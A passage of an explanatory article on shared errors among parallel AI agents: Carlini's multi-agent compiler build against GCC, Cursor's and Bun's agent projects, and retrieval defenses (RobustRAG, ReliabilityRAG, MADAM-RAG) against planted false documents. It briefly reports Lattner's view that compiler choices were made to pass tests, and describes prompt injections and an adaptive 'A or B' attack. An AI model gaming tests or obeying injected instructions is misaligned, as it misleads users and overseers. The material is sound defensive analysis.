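The best size for the subset depends on how many faults remain. If three files are faulty, a subset of a third of the files has the best chance of containing exactly one of them. But if 30 of the 100 files were faulty, ten random files would contain exactly one faulty file only 11% of the time, while three random files would do so 45% of the time. So it makes sense to start with small subsets and enlarge them as the agents fix bugs. Carlini doesn't report the proportions he used, beyond saying that GCC built most of the files.

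Small subsets rarely include all the files needed to reproduce a failure that occurs only in combination. The chance that a random tenth of 100 files contains both files in a given pair is 10/100 × 9/99, or about one in 110. With half of the files, it is about one in four. Carlini found such pairs after the agents had dealt with the single faults. He used delta debugging, which repeatedly removes parts of a failing combination and keeps what still fails. Permanently dividing the files into ten groups would cover every file without overlap, but two files from different groups would never be tested together.

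### A different sample of tests for each agent

Carlini also gave each agent its own random sample of the ordinary tests. He had noticed that Claude can't tell how much time is passing and will spend hours running tests if nothing stops it, so the harness included a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests.

Each agent ran the same sample of tests on every run, so if a test passed before a change and failed after it, the agent knew that something had broken. With a new sample each time, a failing test might have been failing before the change.

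The samples differed between agents, which matters most for a fault that breaks only one test. A 10% sample takes roughly a tenth of the time but has a 90% chance of missing such a fault, and that chance would be the same if all sixteen agents ran the same sample. With sixteen independent samples, the chance that at least one agent runs the failing test is 81% for 10% samples and 15% for 1% samples.

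Faults that break many tests are easier to catch. If a change breaks 20 tests, a single agent that runs a 10% sample of the tests has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure, while one that runs a 1% sample has about an 18% chance.

But the agent that detects a fault is often not the one that caused it. An agent can break a test outside its own sample and merge the change, leaving the others to discover the damage. Near the end of the project, new features often broke parts of the compiler that had worked. Carlini responded with automatic tests and stricter rules for accepting changes. He doesn't say whether the small samples contributed to the problem.

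### The reference compiler as a shared input

The remedy gave the agents different bugs to work on, but made them all depend on GCC. In the example, GCC builds 90 of the 100 files. If GCC mistranslated a file, the error would be in 90% of the agents' builds, and the agents would look for the cause in files their own compiler had translated correctly.

First building the whole kernel with GCC guards against any such error that stops the kernel from working, just as running a reference solution can expose a broken test harness. It doesn't catch errors that the startup test misses, and comparing two compilers can't reveal a mistake that both make.

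Claude may have learned some of its compiler design from GCC. Chris Lattner, who founded the LLVM compiler project, says in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that the model's training data clearly included the code of GCC and LLVM, and that Claude in effect translated large parts of it into Rust, the language of the new compiler. Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. They couldn't look up GCC's code, but the model could still draw on what it learned in training. If GCC implements part of the C language incorrectly, the new compiler could therefore repeat the error, and comparing the two compilers would not expose it.

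The finished compiler also relied on GCC for some steps. Linux allows 32 kilobytes for a piece of startup code on x86 processors, and the new compiler's version took more than 60, so it called GCC for that part. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, the programs that turn a compiler's output into a runnable file. Anthropic's later description of the project, *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, lists a built-in assembler and linker as the default.

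Some checks don't need a second compiler. YARPGen, which generates random C programs as tests, works out what each program should print. Another approach is to prove mathematically that the compiler preserves the meaning of every program. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote both a compiler and proofs that a computer can check. But the agent also wrote the definition of the programming language, and if that definition is wrong, the proofs will confirm that the compiler follows the wrong rules.

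### Testing the compiler from outside

Carlini's account is the only evidence for how the agents got stuck and recovered. He doesn't report how long the stall lasted or how much faster the work went afterward, and he didn't run a second team without GCC for comparison. Outside experts have examined the compiler, whose source code is public, but not the claim about parallel work.

John Regehr (2026), whose research group created YARPGen and a similar tool called Csmith, became interested after another user's tests showed that the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr ran YARPGen himself, reduced each failing program to a few lines, and had OpenAI's Codex fix the bug. After 11 fixes, overnight runs of about 200,000 programs from each tool produced no mistranslations. At the original rates, the compiler would have mistranslated roughly 28,000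 of the Csmith programs and 10,000 of the YARPGen programs.

The 11 bugs were basic, and many involved conversions between signed and unsigned numbers. Regehr says a serious compiler would not contain such mistakes. This compiler could build Linux despite them, so a working kernel and a 99% pass rate are weaker evidence of correctness than they seem.

Lattner thought several design choices were meant to pass the tests, and he expected the compiler to do badly on other programs. Regehr's results are evidence against a strong version of that criticism, since Codex needed only 11 repairs to make the compiler handle a wide range of unfamiliar programs. But the two tools generate programs that use only part of C, and Regehr expects more bugs in how the compiler handles the rest. Carlini recommends against using the compiler because nobody has validated its correctness.

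Regehr's method also depended on reference compilers, since he gave Codex access to GCC and LLVM. Codex once went badly wrong because the shortened program contained undefined behavior, meaning code for which the C standard requires no particular result. Two correct compilers can produce different results for such a program, so a difference doesn't prove that either has a bug.

### Other projects with parallel agents

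Teams at the code-editor company Cursor had similar problems but no reference program. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents that coordinated through one shared file, which they locked while changing it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Carlini's sixteen agents also used locks, but each task had its own file, which may explain why he reports no such delay.

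Cursor later used planning agents to divide the work of building a web browser among hundreds of others. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that when every change had to be completely correct, one typo could stop the whole system, and many agents would try to fix it at once and get in each other's way. This supports Carlini's account of the kernel, but Cursor used a different remedy, letting agents continue while some errors remained and assuming another agent would soon fix them. Lin suggests a final repair pass before release.

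Carlini tightened the checks on new changes and Lin relaxed them, but their advice conflicts less than it seems to. A check can hold back one agent's faulty change while the other agents keep working, whereas requiring the whole program to be correct before anyone proceeds lets any error stop every agent. Cursor's browser was also a research project, so a few remaining errors did little harm.

A later project had something close to Carlini's reference compiler. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this isn't independent evidence about Claude. Agents could translate Bun's 1,448 Zig files separately while reviewers compared each new file with the original.

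The agents soon interfered with each other. Several shared one working copy of the code, and within about two minutes one had set aside uncommitted changes and another had reset the copy. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the work among four copies, with 16 agents on each. When the translated program didn't compile, Claude fixed the errors one crate at a time, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Rust compiles each crate separately, so crates offer another way to divide the work.

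The Zig version was also a shared input. If an agent faithfully translated a mistake in it, a reviewer who only compared the two files would approve the translation. Rust's compiler gave some protection independent of the Zig version because it rejects many of the memory errors that had prompted the rewrite, but it can't detect ordinary mistakes in what the program calculates.

Projects that translate or replace an older program are the most likely to have a reference, because the older program can serve as one. A new product usually has none. Its developers can sometimes use their last working version to find bugs introduced since then, but that version can't show how a new feature should behave.

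A reference program is also less useful for dividing the work when the parts strongly affect one another. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Siddharth Mishra-Sharma (2026) had Claude write a program that calculates properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. A small error in an early stage shifts every later result, so he suggests that this task may better suit a single agent that traces differences from CLASS, an existing program, through the calculation.

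His target was agreement with CLASS to within 0.1%, about how closely CLASS agrees with CAMB, the other standard program. If Claude's program differed from CLASS by less than that, the comparison could not show which was more accurate. For a while Claude also tested its program with only one set of physical assumptions, though CLASS could have supplied results for others, so Claude could miss errors that appeared only with those.

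## Giving each agent different documents

In the compiler project, each agent tested a different set of files so that they could find different bugs. A developer can divide documents in the same way. If ten agents each read a different web page, a false page misleads one agent instead of all ten. In He and Yu's simulation, separating the evidence prevented most wrong approvals, but the simulation represented reviewers as random draws instead of using language models. Other researchers have tested the idea with real language models, mostly against an attacker who plants a false page.

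### One answer from each page

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as RobustRAG. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved documents. An ordinary system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a false passage can change how the model treats the rest. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers.

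A majority vote is enough for multiple-choice questions. With open questions, a simple vote would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. For short answers, RobustRAG therefore counts keywords:

1. The model answers from each passage, or replies that it doesn't know.
2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, however often it appears there.
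3. The program keeps keywords that appear in at least a fifth of the answers, or in three answers if that is fewer.
4. The model writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages.

If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword has to appear in two of them, so one false passage can't introduce "Fuji" by itself. But if only five produce an answer, one passage is enough, and the model then has to choose between Everest and Fuji.

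Keywords lose too much of a longer text, such as a biography, so RobustRAG builds these one word or part of a word at a time. For each passage, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the program adds up each word's probabilities across the passages. If the top word leads by more than a set margin, the program uses it. Otherwise it uses the word the model would choose without any passages.

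A false passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. Suppose nine sound passages give "physicist" a total of 7.5 and "chemist" 1.0, and the required margin is 4. A false tenth passage can raise "chemist" to 2.0 at most. "Physicist" still leads by at least 5.5, so the program chooses it.

Xiang and colleagues tested both rules on 100 questions about current events from RealtimeQA, with ten passages per question. One of their attacks was a prompt injection, which is text in a document that gives the model instructions, for example to ignore its other instructions and give a particular answer. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 7B, a small model.

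| | All passages together | Keyword rule | Word-by-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false passage | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| One passage with a prompt injection | 1% | 64% | 59% |
| One passage with a false claim | 9% | 64% | 60% |
| Guaranteed against any one added passage | | 34% | 31% |

The last row gives the share of questions for which a calculation proves that no single added passage could make the answer wrong. This share is much lower than the measured accuracy, partly because there may be worse attacks than the two tested. For multiple-choice questions, the guaranteed share was 69%, much closer to the 78% accuracy without an attack.

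In a timing test with another small model, Mistral 7B, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as the ordinary system. It took less than ten times as long because each call to the model covers only one passage.

### The lead that a vote needs

The guarantee for a plain vote is easy to derive. Suppose the leading answer has *a* votes and a rival has *b*. One corrupted document changes at most one vote. At worst, the leader loses that vote and the rival gains it, which shortens the lead by two. After *r* corrupted documents, the leader has at least *a* − *r* votes and the rival at most *b* + *r*. The leader is therefore certain to win if

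a − r > b + r, which is the same as a − b > 2r

Ten documents that split 7 to 3 give a lead of 4.

| Corrupted documents (r) | 2r | Worst possible result | Is the winner certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 to 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 5 to 5 | No, the vote may be tied |
| 3 | 6 | 4 to 6 | No, the rival may win |

Xiang and colleagues use a slightly different condition. Their attacker adds false pages to the search results, which pushes the lowest-ranked pages off the list. They therefore count only the votes from pages that are sure to stay, and require a lead greater than *r* among those votes. This condition can guarantee more results. For example, if the two lowest-ranked of ten pages both voted for the minority and the other eight split 7 to 1, two false pages can at most narrow the result to 7 to 3.

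The 2*r* rule also works in reverse. If the vote is 7 to 3 and a developer is confident that at most one page is false, they know that replacing that page with a sound one would not change the winner. The winner can still be wrong, for example if all seven pages in the majority are out of date.

The developer can also have the model read several passages at a time, which tends to improve each answer but leaves fewer votes. With ten separate passages, a unanimous vote withstands four false passages, because the six remaining votes still outnumber the four false ones. With five pairs, it withstands only two false passages. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, the word-by-word rule lowered Mistral's accuracy by 7 percentage points when there was no attack. Grouping the passages in threes removed this loss but weakened the guarantee.

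### Choosing documents before reading them together

RobustRAG discards much of the text before the model writes its final answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to trust. Three of the researchers also worked on RobustRAG.

Their program drops any document that the model can't use to answer the question. A small language model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the program finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked documents. The model then reads the chosen documents together and answers.

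The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents and a prompt injection in the first or last document. The questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. GPT-4o judged the answers and rated the biographies out of 100.

| | Questions: clean | False first | False last | Biographies: clean | False first | False last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents together | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
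| RobustRAG, keyword rule | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

On clean documents, RobustRAG lost 6 points on the questions and 20 on the biographies, while ReliabilityRAG lost less than one point on each. Since both methods begin with a separate answer from each document, most of RobustRAG's loss probably comes from how it combines the answers. ReliabilityRAG is slower than an ordinary system, typically taking 0.61 seconds per question with Mistral 7B instead of 0.17.

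Shen and colleagues prove that their method very probably excludes every false document if the list is long, at most a fifth of its documents are false, and the contradiction checker rarely errs. With a perfect checker, the method works as long as fewer than half of the documents are false. In a test with four false documents out of ten, the method's accuracy was about 52%, compared with 26% for RobustRAG.

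An attacker who knows the method can plant the answer "A or B", where A is true and B is false, because the checker seldom treats this as contradicting A. In a test on the top document out of 50, this raised the share of questions on which the document survived the selection from 61% to 72%. Final accuracy didn't fall, however, because the model often chose A.

Several methods from 2026 also depend on most documents being sound. *RAGSentinel* (2026), for example, removes documents that a second model represents differently from the rest, and its filtering is guaranteed only if most documents are sound. *PRA-RAG* (2026) criticizes how much computation RobustRAG needs and proposes another way to combine answers with a proven guarantee.

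### Agents that debate their documents

A vote works badly when a question has several right answers. For example, "Michael Jordan" could mean the basketball player born in 1963 or the professor born in 1956. If most pages are about the player, a vote on when Michael Jordan was born leaves out the professor's birth year.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate method for solving this, called MADAM-RAG. Each agent answers from its own document, and another agent summarizes the answers and the reasons for them. The agents then read the summary and can revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

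The researchers compared this with giving one model all the documents. On FaithEval, where some documents contain subtle false changes, accuracy rose from 27.3% to 43.1% with Llama 3.3 70B and from 21.0% to 38.5% with GPT-4o-mini. The gains were much smaller on RAMDocs, the researchers' own collection, which mixes ambiguous questions with false and irrelevant documents. Accuracy there rose from 32.6% to 34.4% with Llama and from 25.0% to 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini. With ten documents and three rounds, the method makes up to 33 model calls instead of one.

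Wang and colleagues set no limit on the number of false documents, and the debate does not have the guarantee of a plain vote, because one document can change more than one vote. After the first round, every agent has read a summary that a false document may have influenced.

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) built a version of MADAM-RAG with GPT-5-mini and tested it on 921 questions with ten documents each. When none of the documents were false, it answered 56.6% of the questions correctly and gave no answer to 41.4%, compared with about 92% correct for three other systems. The agents in this version read one another's full answers instead of a summary, so the result may not apply to the original. But it shows that debate can greatly reduce the number of correct answers even when no documents are false.

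Korn also planted one persuasive false document per question, which described the sources supporting the true answer as outdated. An ordinary system that read all ten documents together repeated the false answer on 81.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. A system that wrote small programs to search and compare a larger body of text did so on only 24.4%. That system didn't assign documents to separate agents, so dividing documents among agents is not the only way to limit the damage from a false document.

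### Questions that need two documents

Suppose someone asks which of two bridges opened first, and each opening date is in a different document. An agent that reads only one of them can't answer. If the developer randomly divides ten documents among five agents, two each, the chance that one agent gets both relevant documents is one in nine. With two agents reading five each, the chance is four in nine. Even then, only one of the two agents can answer from its documents.

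Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer. For other questions, they suggest asking for each fact separately, so that the agents would vote on one bridge's date and then on the other's. This works if the developer can divide the question correctly, but each additional vote is another chance for error. If each vote is independently right 95% of the time, both dates are right about 90% of the time.

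ReliabilityRAG lets the model read the chosen documents together, but it would probably drop both bridge documents beforehand because neither answers the question by itself. Its good results on biographies don't show that it can handle questions that need two documents, since one page about a person is enough to write a short biography. A developer would therefore have to split the question into parts before selecting the documents.

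### Copied pages and poor majorities

The vote guarantee is based on the number of wrong documents, but one error can make several copied pages wrong. If *c* pages copy one source, an error there can change *c* votes, so the lead has to be greater than 2*c*. Suppose ten pages split 7 to 3, and three of the seven copied the same press release. The lead of 4 is enough to withstand one wrong page, but an error in the release could change three votes and make the result 4 to 6.

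If the three copies count as one vote, the result is 5 to 3. A lead of 2 is too small to guarantee the result against even one error.

All the pages may also come from one search engine. Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can't take over many of the top results, which is reasonable for a popular subject but not for one like Germain's hot dog contest. ReliabilityRAG relies on the ranking even more. In tests with 50 documents and Mistral 7B, it gave more weight to higher-ranked documents. A false document ranked last passed its selection step on 0.8% of questions, and accuracy was 72%. One ranked first passed on 61%, and accuracy fell to 55%.

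Many poor pages can outvote one good page even when no one has planted the poor ones. If nine shops' pages show an old price and the manufacturer's page shows the new one, the old price wins 9 to 1. Because it leads by 8 votes, the guarantee ensures that it still wins if three pages are corrupted.

Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect on 200 questions that each had two right answers, with one document supporting each answer. As they added false documents, up to a maximum of three, accuracy fell by 46% for a model that read all the documents together. Accuracy also fell for the debating agents, but they still did best.

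Xiang and colleagues ignore dates and rankings because an attacker can manipulate both. A developer guarding only against ordinary errors can use such information. For example, the European Chemicals Agency's own record of a hazard code should outweigh any number of sellers' pages.

### Varying the search

A developer can have each agent search differently instead of dividing one list of results among them. The table shows which errors this could confine to some agents and which could still affect all of them.

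| What differs between agents | Error it may keep from some agents | Error that may still reach all |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the query | A misleading word that brings up the wrong pages | A false page that ranks high for every wording |
| Search engine | A bad ranking, or a page missing from one index | A false page in every index |
| Date of the pages | A recent false edit, or an outdated value | A mistake that nobody has corrected for years |
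| Type of data, such as a news article and a database | A reporter's mistake in copying a figure | A wrong measurement behind both |

Agents that use different queries can still find the same pages. The developer should compare the URLs the agents open and trace important figures to their original sources before counting the agents' answers as separate evidence.

The experiments with RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG used Google Search, so they don't show whether a second search engine would reduce joint errors. *Beyond Component Strength* (2025) tested hybrid retrieval, which usually combines a search for matching words with a search for similar meaning. Hybrid retrieval brought no benefit by itself, but combined with checks by several models and an adjustable confidence threshold, it helped reduce the share of unanswered questions from 40% to 2%. The study used only 50 questions and 57 documents,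 and it didn't measure whether agents' errors coincided.

A developer can test this by running the same questions with shared and with varied searches, then counting how often each agent is wrong and how often agents are wrong together. An invented example with three agents shows why both counts matter.

| | One agent wrong | Shared failures | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same search | 10% | 5% | 5.8% |
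| Different searches, equally good | 10% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Different searches, poorer pages | 14% | 2% | 6.0% |

In the last row, the beta factor falls from 50% to 14%, but the vote is wrong slightly more often than with the same search. The agents share fewer errors but make more of their own.

### When the protection is worth its cost

Whether splitting the documents pays depends on how often one of them is false. If that happens on a fraction *q* of questions, expected accuracy is

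(1 − q) × accuracy on clean documents + q × accuracy with a false document

The table applies this to GPT-4o-mini's results on Natural Questions, with the false document in first place.

| Questions with a false document | All documents together | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.6% | 60.4% | 66.0% |
| 1% | 66.2% | 60.4% | 65.9% |
| 5% | 64.8% | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| 20% | 59.5% | 59.8% | 64.7% |

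RobustRAG loses 6.2 points on clean documents and gains 26.4 when one is false, so it helps overall if more than 6.2 / (6.2 + 26.4) = 19% of questions have a false document. For ReliabilityRAG, the threshold is about 2%, though its 0.6-point loss on clean documents is small enough to be due to chance. Ordinary mistakes may be less persuasive than a prompt injection, which would raise both thresholds.

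The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. An error from a shared document can do more harm because the agents agree on it and nobody is likely to check it. If errors on questions with a false document do ten times as much harm as other errors, RobustRAG breaks even at about 2.3%. A developer could also use the slower method only for questions where a wrong answer would be especially harmful.

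Some models may lose no accuracy when they read documents separately. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *To Isolate or to Score?*, tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On ordinary trivia questions, having Llama 3.1 8B answer from each document separately and then vote raised its accuracy from 29.8% to 79.6%. The researchers conclude that reading several documents at once had confused the model. Mistral 7B, which started at 67.6%, improved by only 4 points. On questions with contradictory documents, a fuller version of the method lowered the stronger Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 60.8% to 58.6%.

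That version also has three agents score the documents before the vote, which takes about four times as many calls. The scoring gave Llama no clear benefit, but with contradictory documents the full version raised Mistral's accuracy from 24.5% to 43.5%. A developer who switches models therefore has to test again whether the benefit justifies the extra calls.
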